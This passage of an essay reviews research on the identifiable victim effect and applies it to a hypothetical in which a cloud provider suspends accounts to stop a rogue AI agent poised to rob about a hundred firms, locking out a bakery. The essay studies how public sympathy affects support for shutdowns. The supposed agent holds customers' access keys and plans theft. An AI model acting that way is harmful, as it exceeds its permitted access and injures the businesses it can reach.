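### Limited attention or suppressed emotion

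Psychic numbing has two main competing explanations. Slovic and Västfjäll attribute it to limited attention. In their account, people can picture one person in trouble and feel for that person, but can give each member of a group only a little attention. Västfjäll and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt less sympathy for a child when other children were also in view.

The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne argued in 2011 that groups can arouse strong feelings, but that people suppress them because helping many victims would be expensive and distressing. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) describes Cameron and Payne's main test, in which 120 participants read about one or eight children in Darfur. Those who knew they would have to say how much they would donate felt more compassion for the one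 child, while those who did not expect the question felt more for the eight.

Hagman and colleagues found a flaw in this evidence for suppression. The compassion scale included a question about whether it was appropriate to give money to the children, so even participants who expected no request had a reason to think about donating. When Hagman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 Americans and the original materials, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request.

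The replication removes most of the support that the original test gave to the suppression account. It doesn't support the attention account either, because limited attention should have reduced compassion for the eight. Västfjäll and colleagues argue against suppression on separate grounds. People who suppress their feelings should end up less upset, but in their studies negative feelings did not fall as the number of children grew. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that the two explanations can both be true.

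Whether suppression or limited attention explains the numbness matters for a shutdown, because most onlookers won't be asked for money. A newspaper reader who learns that an agent was about to rob a hundred firms doesn't expect such a request, so under the suppression account the reader has little reason to go numb. Limited attention would still blunt the reader's concern. The provider's staff, however, have to live with the decision. If Cameron and Payne are right, they are the people most likely to suppress their feelings about the thousands of customers they locked out.

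### How long sympathy lasts

In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a young Syrian boy who had drowned and lay face down on a Turkish beach. Slovic led a study of donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees, and KPBS (2017) reported its figures. Donations surged but were falling by the second week, when they still topped $45,400. After six weeks they were down to around $6,500, about 86% less, though still above their level before the photographs appeared.

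Monthly giving lasted longer. The number of people signing up to donate every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few of them had cancelled by January 2016. A monthly donor needs to be moved only once, because the payments continue until the donor cancels.

These figures come from one charity and have no comparison group, and the refugee crisis was in the news that September for other reasons too. The money could not help Kurdi and went to other refugees, so a single identified victim raised help for a large group of statistical victims, at least for a few weeks.

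Anger about the bakery may fade just as quickly. If the provider restores the account on Monday, few readers will remember it in November. But if the provider responds in the first week by changing its procedure, the change will last, much as a monthly payment continues after someone signs up for it. The new rule will slow down later suspensions long after people have forgotten why it exists.

### Numbing on both sides of a shutdown

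The earlier calculation of when opposition exceeds support assumed that concern adds up person by person, so *w* had to exceed about 8.3 for twelve identified customers to outweigh a hundred firms. Under the concave curve, with the weight *w* multiplying concern for the customers as a group, opposition exceeds support when *w* × *b*^0.5 > *v*^0.5, or *w* > (*v*/*b*)^0.5. The threshold falls to about 2.9. If readers think only of the bakery, the threshold falls from 100 to 10.

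To outweigh 10,000 prevented victims, the bakery would need a weight above 10,000 on the linear curve but only above 100 on the concave one. On the illustrative curve that rises and then falls, it would need a weight above 4.8, which is less than the 8.3 needed to outweigh a hundred firms. If total concern does fall when there are very many victims, a shutdown that prevents a very large disaster could be easier to oppose than one that prevents a modest one.

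Numbing also reduces concern for bystanders when there are many of them. Suppose a developer switches off a model and 10,000 businesses lose service. On the concave curve, onlookers care about each business a hundredth as much as they would about one business alone. If the shutdown also protects 10,000 others, numbing affects both groups equally, and any *w* above 1 again turns opinion against the shutdown. A reporter who profiles all the businesses in one suburb may arouse less sympathy than one who profiles a single clinic, since Kogut and Ritov found that identifying eight children did not bring the group more help.

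If one bystander, such as the clinic, became widely known, readers would respond to it as they would to a lone victim, without this numbing. Prevented victims rarely become known in this way.

Slovic describes a case in which one animal seems to have changed a protective policy. During the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the authorities slaughtered millions of farm animals to stop the disease from spreading. The killing continued even as the epidemic waned and campaigners called for it to end. Then a newspaper printed a photograph of Phoenix, a 12-day-old calf due for slaughter, and the government changed its policy. By then the government had less to lose by giving way, so the photograph may have affected only the timing of the change. A provider would also have less to lose by giving way if the agent had been quiet for a week and one customer's account was still locked.

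## How large the effect is after replication

The experiments that made the identifiable victim effect famous were small, with 76 to 247 participants each. Researchers have since averaged such results, corrected the average for bias, and repeated the best-known experiments with far more people. The effect now looks much smaller than it did in 2007.

### The average of 41 comparisons

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley averaged the results of 41 comparisons from 13 articles. In each comparison, some people read about an identified victim and others read about an unidentified victim or a statistic. The average correlation between identification and helping was *r* = .05, with a 95% confidence interval of .003 to .10, which only just excludes zero.

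To make a correlation easier to picture, statisticians often convert it into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals differ from one another.) For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.10 / √0.9975 ≈ 0.10.

If *d* = 0.10, a random person who read about the identified victim has about a 53% chance of giving more than a random person who didn't. This chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The formula assumes that gifts in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Real gifts don't follow a bell curve, because many people give nothing or a round sum, so the 53% is approximate.

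Lee and Feeley tested whether 15 characteristics of the studies changed the effect. Only the number of identified victims made a reliable difference. The 33 comparisons with a single identified victim averaged *r* = .10, and the eight with an identified group averaged −.09, which fits the singularity effect.

They also listed the conditions in which the average differed reliably from zero. These included a photograph (.07), a child (.07), poverty as the cause of the need (.08), a victim who was not responsible for it (.06) and gifts of actual money (.08). This list is weaker evidence than it looks, because studies with a photograph averaged .07 and studies without one averaged .01, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (*p* = .47). If the list is right, the effect is less likely to apply to the bakery's owner, who is an adult with a business problem.

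The meta-analysis left out Small and Loewenstein's experiments, so its average doesn't settle how much it matters that somebody has already chosen the victim.

### Publication bias and the corrected average

Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish results that support a hypothesis than results that don't. It inflates the effects reported by small studies the most. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.10 and a team tests 50 people in each group. The two averages must differ by about 0.40 standard deviations to count as significant. If only significant results are published, every published study of this size that supports the hypothesis will report an effect about four times the true size or larger.

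Lee and Feeley looked for this bias with a funnel plot, a chart of each study's result against its precision. The chart is lopsided when small studies with disappointing results are missing, and they saw no serious asymmetry. However, they used a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. That assumption keeps one huge study from dominating the average. The data included a study of 12,802 people with a correlation of .004. If the true correlations varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, that study would count only about twice as much as a study of 100. Majumder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* that the three studies with the most statistical power all had effects close to zero.

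Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same studies and corrected for publication bias. They found moderate evidence of bias, and the average effect fell from .05 to .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. They reported a Bayes factor of 14.93 against the effect.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the data were 14.93 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Someone who began undecided should end up about 94% confident that there is no effect. Someone who began 90% confident that there is an effect should drop to about 38% confidence.

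| Estimate | *r* | *d* | Chance that the person who read about identified victims gives more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five earlier papers | .27 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Lee and Feeley, one identified victim | .10 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Lee and Feeley, all comparisons | .05 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Lee and Feeley, a group of identified victims | −.09 | −0.18 | 45% |
| Maier and colleagues, corrected for bias | .002 | 0.004 | 50.1% |

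In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) calculated the average in the top row from papers that include Kogut and Ritov's and the Rokia study. Anyone who knows the effect only from these papers will expect it to be more than five times as large as Lee and Feeley's average.

The corrected figure is an average over several statistical models, including some that assume no effect, so it does not measure how large the effect is if it exists. The Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts, so odds of 15 to 1 against a moderate effect may be much weaker evidence against a tiny one. Nobody could confirm a correlation of .002 by experiment, because that would take about two million participants.

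Research on giving has wider problems of this kind. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. Among the papers they could check automatically, 46% contained a statistical error, and 13% contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant. About 70% of the errors that changed significance favoured the hypothesis under test. Still, about 60% of replications in the field reached the same conclusion as the original study, so one should not simply expect a replication to fail.

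### Repeating the two best-known experiments

Maier and colleagues also repeated Small and colleagues' comparison between Rokia and the statistics. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and the upper end of the 95% interval was only 0.3%. Since 0.3% corresponds to a correlation of about .055, the replication rules out an effect near the *d* of 0.55 in the earlier papers, but does not quite rule out Lee and Feeley's correlation of .05.

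Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, which compared one sick child with eight. Their sample, after exclusions, was 1,835 Americans, more than fifteen times the size of the original sample. Participants read that the child or children would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a drug. Some saw names, ages and the original photographs, which were slightly distorted to protect the children's identities. Participants then imagined they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give.

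Participants offered about $3 on average whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw details. Identification, the number of children, and the combination of the two had no reliable effect on the amount offered, though the combination had mattered most in the original study. They had no reliable effect on distress or sympathy either.

Some versions described the children as Russian and gave them Russian names. Participants offered these children less than children described as American (*d* = 0.24), so they were responding to what they read. The experiment could therefore detect a difference less than half as large as the one in the earlier papers on identification.

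Majumder and colleagues add that giving the same amount for one child and for eight is still a strange way to decide. The drug cost $500,000 in both versions, so a dollar given to the group did eight times as much good. If onlookers who read about only one side care as much about one business as about a hundred, the bakery can receive as much concern as the hundred firms kept from harm, even if being identified adds none.

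### Comparing like with like

Rokia's appeal and the statistical appeal differed in so many ways that even a successful replication would have been hard to interpret. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, removed most of these differences. They gave 1,085 Americans one of two versions of a story about hunger, identical except that one was about Rokia and the other about "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to charity. Neither the number of victims nor the image reliably affected the amount they would give, their feelings or their willingness to volunteer.

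In another experiment, Hart and colleagues showed 924 people an appeal for single mothers in the United States or Kenya. It featured one named woman, five named women, statistics about millions, or one woman together with the statistics. The four versions again produced no reliable differences. Unlike in the Rokia experiment, adding statistics to a single woman's story did not reduce gifts.

The 2018 experiments also measured support for government policies, which is closer to an opinion about a shutdown than a donation is, and found no difference in either direction. Earlier research had suggested that individual stories might reduce support. Hart and colleagues cite studies by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after reading statistics about poverty than after reading about one poor person. In an earlier study by Hart, people supported climate policies more when an article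 described the danger to many polar bears instead of one. Given the 2018 results, a newspaper profile of the baker might do little to change readers' views on whether providers should suspend accounts.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that their samples could not reliably detect very small effects. If the true correlation is .05, an experiment with 1,085 people has about a 38% chance of finding it, and an 80% chance would require about 3,100 people. A null result from one online experiment is therefore good evidence against the large effects in the early papers, but only weak evidence that the effect is smaller than Lee and Feeley's average.

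### Letters to real donors

Field experiments can be large enough to detect small effects, and they involve people's own money. In *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent letters to 25,797 past charity donors. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about a statistical victim.

If the two letters went out in equal numbers and 5% of recipients normally respond, a rise to about 5.6% would have been statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have missed a relative increase of a few per cent, but is very unlikely to have missed a doubling. Lesner and Rasmussen also looked at payments to the charity's other campaigns. They found some evidence that receiving a letter reduced those payments, whichever letter it was. Lee and Feeley had already included this experiment in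 their meta-analysis, so it should not be counted twice.

The main field evidence in favour of the effect comes from India. The INFORMS press release *Carefully choosing your words in a fundraising appeal can increase donations* (2016) describes an experiment by Sudhir, Roy and Cherian for a charity that helps the elderly. They wrote to about 200,000 potential donors and more than 100,000 past donors. Among the potential donors, an appeal for a named individual raised 110% more than an appeal for an unnamed group. The percentage increase was smaller among past donors. Roy suggests this was because new donors start with less sympathy for the cause.

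This may explain part of the conflict with Lesner and Rasmussen, who wrote only to past donors. If so, the Indian result is more relevant to the bakery, since most newspaper readers have never thought about suspended cloud accounts. But the two Indian letters differed in the number of people as well as in the name, so the 110% figure combines the effect of identifying a victim with the effect of presenting only one. Lake reports that Bekkers and colleagues list the identifiable victim effect among the findings that failed in field experiments.

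A 110% increase can also go with a very small correlation. Suppose that one in 1,000 strangers normally answers such a letter, and that a named individual raises this to 2.1 in 1,000. The charity more than doubles its income, but *r* is only about .014, because nearly everybody gives nothing either way. Similarly, if one reader in 1,000 would normally write to the provider about a suspension, the baker's story could double the number of letters while leaving average opinion almost unchanged. A provider that judges public feeling by the letters it receives would then overestimate the opposition.

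### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

Much of the negative evidence concerns money that people never handed over. Majumder's participants had an imaginary $5, and Hart's participants promised part of a prize they would probably not win. But Lesner and Rasmussen's donors gave their own money, and identifying the victim still made no significant difference.

Vu and colleagues also used real donations. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. Participants could take 60 pence and leave 10 for a poor child, or take 50 pence and give the child 50. In one experiment, with 1,765 people, the researchers paired some participants with a particular child before they chose and the others afterwards. The generous option made up 93% of choices when the child had already been selected and 92% when the child had not. In the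 other experiment, with 1,737 people, it made up 91% of choices for a child with a name and photograph and 93% for a child without them.

Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, because identification has little room to increase generosity when 92% of people are already generous. But other participants had to click a button to find out how their choice would affect the child, and more than half did not click. Far fewer people were generous in this version, which left room for an increase, but the rates were still about the same for the identified child (64%) and the unidentified one (66%).

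The result for a child already chosen is less clear. When participants had to click, 65% were generous to that child and fewer than 60% to a child not yet chosen. Small and Loewenstein would predict a gap in this direction, but Vu and colleagues found no reliable sign that choosing the child beforehand changed how people responded to the hidden information. The evidence is therefore stronger against an effect of names and photographs than against an effect of having a definite victim. The effect of a definite victim matters more for a provider, because its list of 400 accounts fixes the victims before any newspaper prints a photograph.

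Online participants may also be distracted, which could dull their sympathy, but it would be odd if distraction removed only the effect of identification. They still gave less to Russian children, and they became much less generous when they could avoid learning the consequences of their choice. Distraction also can't explain the result Lesner and Rasmussen got from letters sent by post.

Weak pictures are a more plausible explanation for finding no effect. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll first added only a photograph of a small girl to an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People pledged $64.20 on average with the photograph and $72.64 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Suspecting the photograph alone was too weak, the researchers added a name, an age and a story about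 Laura, who is four and enjoys kindergarten because it has toys she doesn't have at home. A further study also used mental imagery to strengthen the emotional impact. These additions raised emotion but not pledges.

A low limit on donations could hide an effect in some of the experiments. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that many people offered the full $5, including about 36% of those who read about identified American children. These people might have offered more for a child who moved them if the limit had been higher. A low limit does not explain the results of Hart and colleagues, whose participants could pledge up to $50 and pledged an average of $12.83 in one experiment and $7.89 in the other. Lesner and Rasmussen's donors were not limited to a few dollars either.

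The best remaining defence of the effect is that it is real in exceptionally emotional cases. Appeals about school toys or chronic poverty, like most fundraising letters, don't resemble the rescue of Jessica McClure or the photograph of Alan Kurdi, so the replications can't rule out a strong response to a case that fills the news for days. But a life-or-death story alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Majumder's participants read about children who would die without treatment and were no more distressed by an identified child than by an unidentified one. The field data don't test this defence, since a charity can't expose only half its donors to a national news story.

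When an ordinary suspension of an AI agent causes a bakery to miss a Saturday's orders, the evidence from charity suggests that a victim's name and photograph would barely move the average onlooker. People could react differently if a patient died because a clinic couldn't open its files, and a provider would be unwise to predict that reaction from the small average effects.

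## What people choose when both groups are in view

Most of the experiments described so far used separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option without seeing the alternative. A donor who reads only about Rokia doesn't choose between her and the three million hungry children in Malawi. In joint evaluation, people judge two options side by side, and may rate them equally or split their money evenly. In a forced choice, people also see both options but have to pick one, as a provider must when it decides whether to suspend 400 accounts.

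Comparing options can reverse a preference. In a 1996 study, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two dictionaries, one with 5,000 entries in mint condition and one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. The intact dictionary drew higher offers when each person saw only one of the two, but people who saw both offered more for the longer one. People can tell that a torn cover is a flaw without a comparison, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 5,000.

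*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes the number of victims as low in evaluability (how easily people can judge something without a comparison) but high in justifiability (whether people think it should influence a decision). A name and a face arouse feeling without any comparison, but most people don't believe that a name makes someone more valuable. If this theory is right, the identifiable victim effect should be strongest when people can't see the alternative, and should weaken or reverse when they can compare the sizes of both groups.

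### Identified patients in three kinds of judgment

Erlandsson ran ten studies on two online survey platforms and collected 9,187 responses. Participants read about medical projects that could each treat a few patients. Some rated a single project from 0 to 100 and said how much of an imaginary budget it deserved. Others rated two projects side by side and divided a budget between them, and the rest had to choose one of two. Anyone who couldn't decide could use a random number generator. Each test had a weak form, in which both projects treated the same number of patients, and a strong form, in which the project Erlandsson expected people to favour treated two fewer than the other.

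Two of the ten studies compared identified patients with statistical ones, one using children with cancer and the other adults with COVID-19. People who saw only one project rated three identified patients above three statistical ones (87 to 80 for the children, 70 to 60 for the adults), but did not give them a reliably larger share of the budget. They rated one identified patient about the same as three statistical ones. When people saw the two projects side by side, they rated the single patient far below the group (63 to 87 for the children, 49 to 77 for the adults).

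The budgets allow a rough estimate of *w*, the weight of one identified victim when a statistical victim counts as 1. With three patients in each project, the identified patients received 56% of the money in the cancer study and 53% in the COVID-19 study. With one identified patient against three statistical ones, the identified patient received 31% and 28%, slightly more than the 25% from an equal split among the four patients. Overall, an identified patient received between 1.1 and 1.35 times as much as a statistical one. For twelve identified customers to outweigh a hundred firms, *w* had to exceed 8.3, or 2.9 if concern grows with the square root of the number of victims. Budget shares may not measure concern exactly, but the weights they imply for identification alone are well below both thresholds.

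Most people showed no preference when the numbers were equal. In the cancer study, 45 of 64 people split the budget evenly, and in the COVID-19 study, 59 of 89 did. A forced choice hides this because people can't say they are indifferent and a slight leaning may determine their choice.

### Delay and anonymity

The table shows some of Erlandsson's forced choices. Each percentage comes from between 56 and 130 people.

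| Project that Erlandsson expected people to favour | Alternative | Chose it with equal numbers | Chose it when it treated fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified children | Statistical children | 73% (3 v 3) | 13% (1 v 3) |
| Identified adults | Statistical adults | 65% (3 v 3) | 13% (1 v 3) |
| Patients now | Patients in a year | 99% (6 v 6) | 80% (4 v 6) |
| Everyone in need | 6 of 100 in need | 84% (6 v 6) | 46% (4 v 6) |
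| Everyone, or 4 of 5, in need | 6 of 100 in need | 77% (6 v 6) | 38% (4 v 6) |
| Patients with healthy habits | Patients who smoke, drink and overeat | 81% (6 v 6) | 59% (4 v 6) |

Erlandsson found the weak form of the effect: when the numbers were equal, more people chose the identified patients than the unidentified ones. When the identified patients were outnumbered, far more people chose the larger group, which is the reverse of the strong form. People favored patients who needed treatment now in both cases, by 67 choices to 1 when the numbers were equal and by 55 to 14 when choosing them meant treating two fewer people.

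The hundred firms that the agent would have robbed are anonymous, and the harm to them is in the future. These results suggest that when people weigh both groups directly, the firms may lose more support because the harm has not happened yet than because they are anonymous. If so, a provider would gain little by making the firms more identifiable, for example by profiling the owner of a typical one. It might gain much more by showing that the agent is already inside some firms' systems.

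This inference calls for caution, partly because the 80% and the 13% come from choices with different ratios. The present patients were outnumbered three to two and the identified patients three to one. The equal-number results avoid this problem and support the same inference. Another of Erlandsson's studies suggests that identified patients would also have lost at four against six. In that study, 78% of people chose six women over six men, a bigger majority than the identified patients had, but only 31% chose four women over six men. People also don't always choose the larger group when it is three times the size. When the single patient was a relative, 70% chose that patient over three strangers, so an employee whose sister owns the bakery should probably not decide about its account.

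Delay also made no clear difference when people read about only one group. Those who read about patients to be treated in a year rated the project at 70, compared with 73 for immediate treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Delay can therefore explain why people neglect the future patients when they compare the two groups, but not how people react to a single group.

The study also did not isolate the effect of delay. The future patients were people who would fall ill later, so there may have been no definite person to picture, as with the Habitat for Humanity family that the charity had not yet chosen. Some of the preference for present patients may be a preference for victims who already exist.

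If people discount future patients at a steady rate, a weekend's delay should also matter much less than a year's. Choosing four patients now over six in a year requires treating one patient now as worth at least 1.5 in a year. Over two days, the same rate gives a weight of only about 1.002. Even if one patient now were worth 100 in a year, the weight over two days would be about 1.03. So delay can matter much in the bakery example only if people treat harm already under way as a separate category, which they may well do. Delay would matter more with an agent that quietly collects passwords to use next year.

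Erlandsson warns that the results might not extend to larger imbalances, such as four patients against 600. People who pass over two extra patients to treat others sooner might not pass over 596 extra patients.

The proportion of patients rescued mattered most to people who saw only one project. They rated a project that treated four patients out of four at 73 and one that treated six out of a hundred at 44, a larger gap than any of the other six effects produced. When people had to choose between the two projects, fewer than half were willing to treat two fewer patients for the sake of the higher proportion. A reader who sees a percentage in a news story with nothing to compare it to may therefore take it more seriously than it deserves.

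The 59% who chose four patients with healthy habits over six without could reflect chance rather than a preference for innocent victims. Even if people do have that preference, it gives them no reason to choose the bakery over the hundred firms or the reverse, because all of them are equally blameless.

### A single child beside seven

Kogut and Ritov had already compared separate and joint evaluation with real money, using different students for each. They paid 185 students 20 shekels each for an unrelated task and invited them to donate to sick children. Students who saw only one appeal gave an average of 9.50 shekels to a single child and 5.60 to a group of seven. Students who saw both appeals and could give to either or both gave an average of 2.45 shekels to the single child and 3.04 to the group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 gave the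 same amount to each. In a last version, students could give to only one appeal, and 43 chose the group, 19 chose the single child, and about a third gave nothing.

All the children had names, ages and pictures, so this experiment compares one victim with many rather than identified victims with statistical ones. Kogut and Ritov took the single child out of the group picture. If the child had been in both options, choosing the single child would have openly placed no value on the other seven, and students might have avoided that choice just to look consistent.

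Erlandsson's studies support only part of this. People again favored the larger group when they could compare the two. But even when each person saw only one group, three identified patients were rated above one, which contradicts the singularity effect.

*The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* (Wiss, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) also used joint evaluation, with participants allocating vaccines. In two of three experiments, identifying a single person had no effect or made participants less willing to allocate vaccines to that person. Identifying a group had a more consistent positive effect. When identification backfired, the cause seemed to be emotional reactance, roughly the irritation people feel when someone is pushing them. A newspaper that dwells too much on the baker's distress could provoke the same reaction.

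Seeing both appeals also made Kogut and Ritov's students less generous. They gave 9.50 shekels to a child they saw alone, but only 5.49 to the two appeals combined. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, found that a second appeal made people more willing to give to the first. They asked 327 Americans whether they would give $75 to cancer research or $15 to an amateur baseball league, though nobody paid. Of the people who saw only the cancer appeal, 44% said they would give, compared with 71% of those who saw it next to the baseball appeal. The people who saw both also thought the cancer gift would do more good.

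The results probably conflict because the alternatives differed. One sick child looks less exceptional next to seven others, while cancer looks more urgent next to a baseball league. The second kind of contrast would help a provider if people think stolen payment details are worse than a day's lost orders. If they think the two harms are about equally bad, the comparison may just make them care less about everyone.

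### One patient or many

The provider can consider the bakery as one customer asking for an exemption, or as one of many customers its rules affect. In 1990 the physician Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that people decide differently depending on which of these perspectives they take. According to Kogut and Ritov's summary, doctors who thought about one patient were more likely to order an additional test, spend time assessing the patient directly and avoid raising some troubling issues than doctors who thought about a group of similar patients. *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?* (DeKay, Hershey and colleagues, 2006) describes another part of the study, in which students were more likely to recommend a risky but on average beneficial treatment to one woman with a blood condition than to many such women.

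If staff at a cloud provider behaved the same way, they would grant individual exemptions that they would never write into a policy, but the finding has not held up. In *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave the story about the blood condition to 1,013 prospective jurors. The strength of the jurors' recommendations did not depend reliably on whether they considered one patient or a group. When the researchers improved the wording of the answers and sorted them into yes and no, the jurors were more likely to recommend treatment for the group than for one patient.

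In the 2006 study, DeKay and colleagues asked 69 junior doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates to rank nine flu vaccines and the option of no vaccine, either for one patient or for 1,000. The average rank of "no vaccine" was 8.4 out of 10 for the single patient and 8.2 for the thousand. The undergraduates expected vaccination to look more attractive for many patients than for one, but their own rankings showed no such difference. DeKay and colleagues also point out a possible flaw in the 1990 study, which tended to express risks as probabilities for one patient and as frequencies for a group. People often reason better with frequencies, so the format could have produced some of the difference found in 1990.

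Kogut and Ritov fairly object that the failed replications they knew of identified the patient only by initials or not at all. A doctor with a patient in the room has much more to react to than two initials on a questionnaire, and so does an employee on the phone with the baker.

### Teaching people about the effect

In their paper comparing Rokia with the statistics, Small and colleagues also tested whether people would treat victims more equally if they knew about the effect. They gave 121 people an appeal for either Rokia or the millions in the statistics. Half first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example.

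| | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift after reading statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only by halving the gifts to Rokia. People who read it did not report reliably weaker feelings about her, but those feelings were less closely correlated with how much they gave (.34, compared with .55 among people who had not read it).

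Telling people that they give "more" to specific victims might suggest that they give too much. Small and colleagues therefore gave the lesson to another 99 people and told half of them that people react "less" to statistics. The wording made no reliable difference.

In a further experiment, 165 people first did one of two exercises. Some solved arithmetic problems, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". The arithmetic group then gave Rokia $1.19 on average and the feelings group gave her $2.34, while both groups gave about $1.50 in response to the statistics. No group skipped the exercises, so the gap could mean that arithmetic lowered gifts or that thinking about feelings raised them. The first explanation seems more likely, because people in the earlier experiment, who did neither exercise,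 gave Rokia $2.38.

These corrections depend on a gap in donations between Rokia and the statistics, which Maier and colleagues did not find in their replication. The average of $2.83 also came from only about 30 people, and if they happened to be unusually generous, the lesson would look more powerful than it was.

If the lesson works as Small and colleagues reported, it is a loss for a charity, because Rokia receives less and nobody receives more. A shutdown decision, however, depends on the balance between the two groups, so making onlookers care less about the baker would weaken opposition to the suspension even if it did nothing for the hundred firms. It would also make them less willing to see the baker compensated for losing a day's orders. Showing people both groups seems better than telling them to distrust their sympathy.

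### Who sees both groups

The provider's incident team can compare both groups on Friday evening because it has at least a rough estimate of each. Judging by Erlandsson's forced choices, the team should have little trouble putting a hundred firms ahead of twelve customers, even after it learns who the customers are. It is more likely to err by waiting, because the customers would lose service at once and the firms are still unharmed. However, the projects in Erlandsson's choices only helped people, while the team would have to harm the twelve customers.

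Someone who reads about the bakery in Saturday's paper sees a story about one business, with the hundred firms mentioned, if at all, in a line from a spokesperson. Large numbers mean little to people without a comparison. In another study by Hsee and colleagues, which Erlandsson cites, people who saw one figure would give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, whereas people who saw both would give almost twice as much for the 200. The reader neglects the hundred firms mainly because the story barely mentions them, though the reader may also rate the bakery's cause somewhat higher because the bakery is identified.

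A provider can also lose sight of one group when a decision passes from one employee to another. The employee who answers the baker's call hears about only one customer. If that employee can restore accounts, they can undo a decision that the incident team made by comparing both groups. To prevent this, the provider could require anyone who lifts a suspension to look first at an estimate of how many firms the account would expose.

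The provider could do the same for the public by saying in the first sentence of its statement that twelve customers are offline for the weekend and about a hundred firms are protected from theft. Reporters may still cut the second figure. Readers may also doubt it, since it comes from the company that suspended the accounts and nobody can check it.

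## Imposing a loss compared with withholding help

In almost every experiment described so far, people decided whom to help. A donor who ignores Rokia leaves her as hungry as before, but a provider that suspends the bakery's account takes away something the bakery had. People might do more to protect an identified victim from a loss than to help one with a gift, or they might object to the loss whether or not the victim is identified. This question is the largest gap in the evidence about shutdowns. Research on harmful actions fills part of the gap, but little of it varies whether the victim is identified.

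### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic with a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing their child. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that most participants answered well below 9 in 10,000, and that these participants accepted about 5 in 10,000 on average. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

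The reluctant participants treated one death from the vaccine as roughly equal to two from the flu. If onlookers doubled the losses from a suspension in the same way, and also gave identified customers the weight of 1.1 to 1.35 that Erlandsson's budgets imply, each locked-out customer would count as much as 2.2 to 2.7 robbed firms. Twelve customers would still not outweigh a hundred firms, though 2.7 is close to the lower of the two thresholds, 2.9. Judgments about a child's death are also a poor guide to judgments about a day's lost orders. People who accept no harm at all from an action would oppose the suspension however many firms it protected.

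Ritov and Baron also described a "risk group" of children whom the vaccine could kill, but parents could not test whether their child belonged to it. Participants became more reluctant to vaccinate, although the overall probability of death stayed the same. People may object more to harming victims who are already determined, even if nobody can identify them. Participants may also just have disliked acting without knowing an important fact. The twelve customers on the provider's list resemble the risk group, since they are certain to lose service but nobody yet knows who they are.

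Baron and Ritov report that the bias shrank sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill the same children who would have died of flu. A provider may be able to make a similar point. The agent already had the bakery's access keys and might have robbed it too, in which case the suspension also protected the bakery it locked out.

Researchers disagree about whether omission bias explains real vaccination decisions. Baron and Ritov cite a study by Asch and colleagues in which the bias was associated with mothers' resistance to the DPT vaccine (against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus). Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found no convincing evidence that the bias drives such decisions. Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* responds to other critics, who suggested that people sometimes prefer action, or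 that they prefer whatever is normal. If people prefer what is normal, a provider that suspends suspicious accounts every week should meet less resistance than one that does it for the first time.

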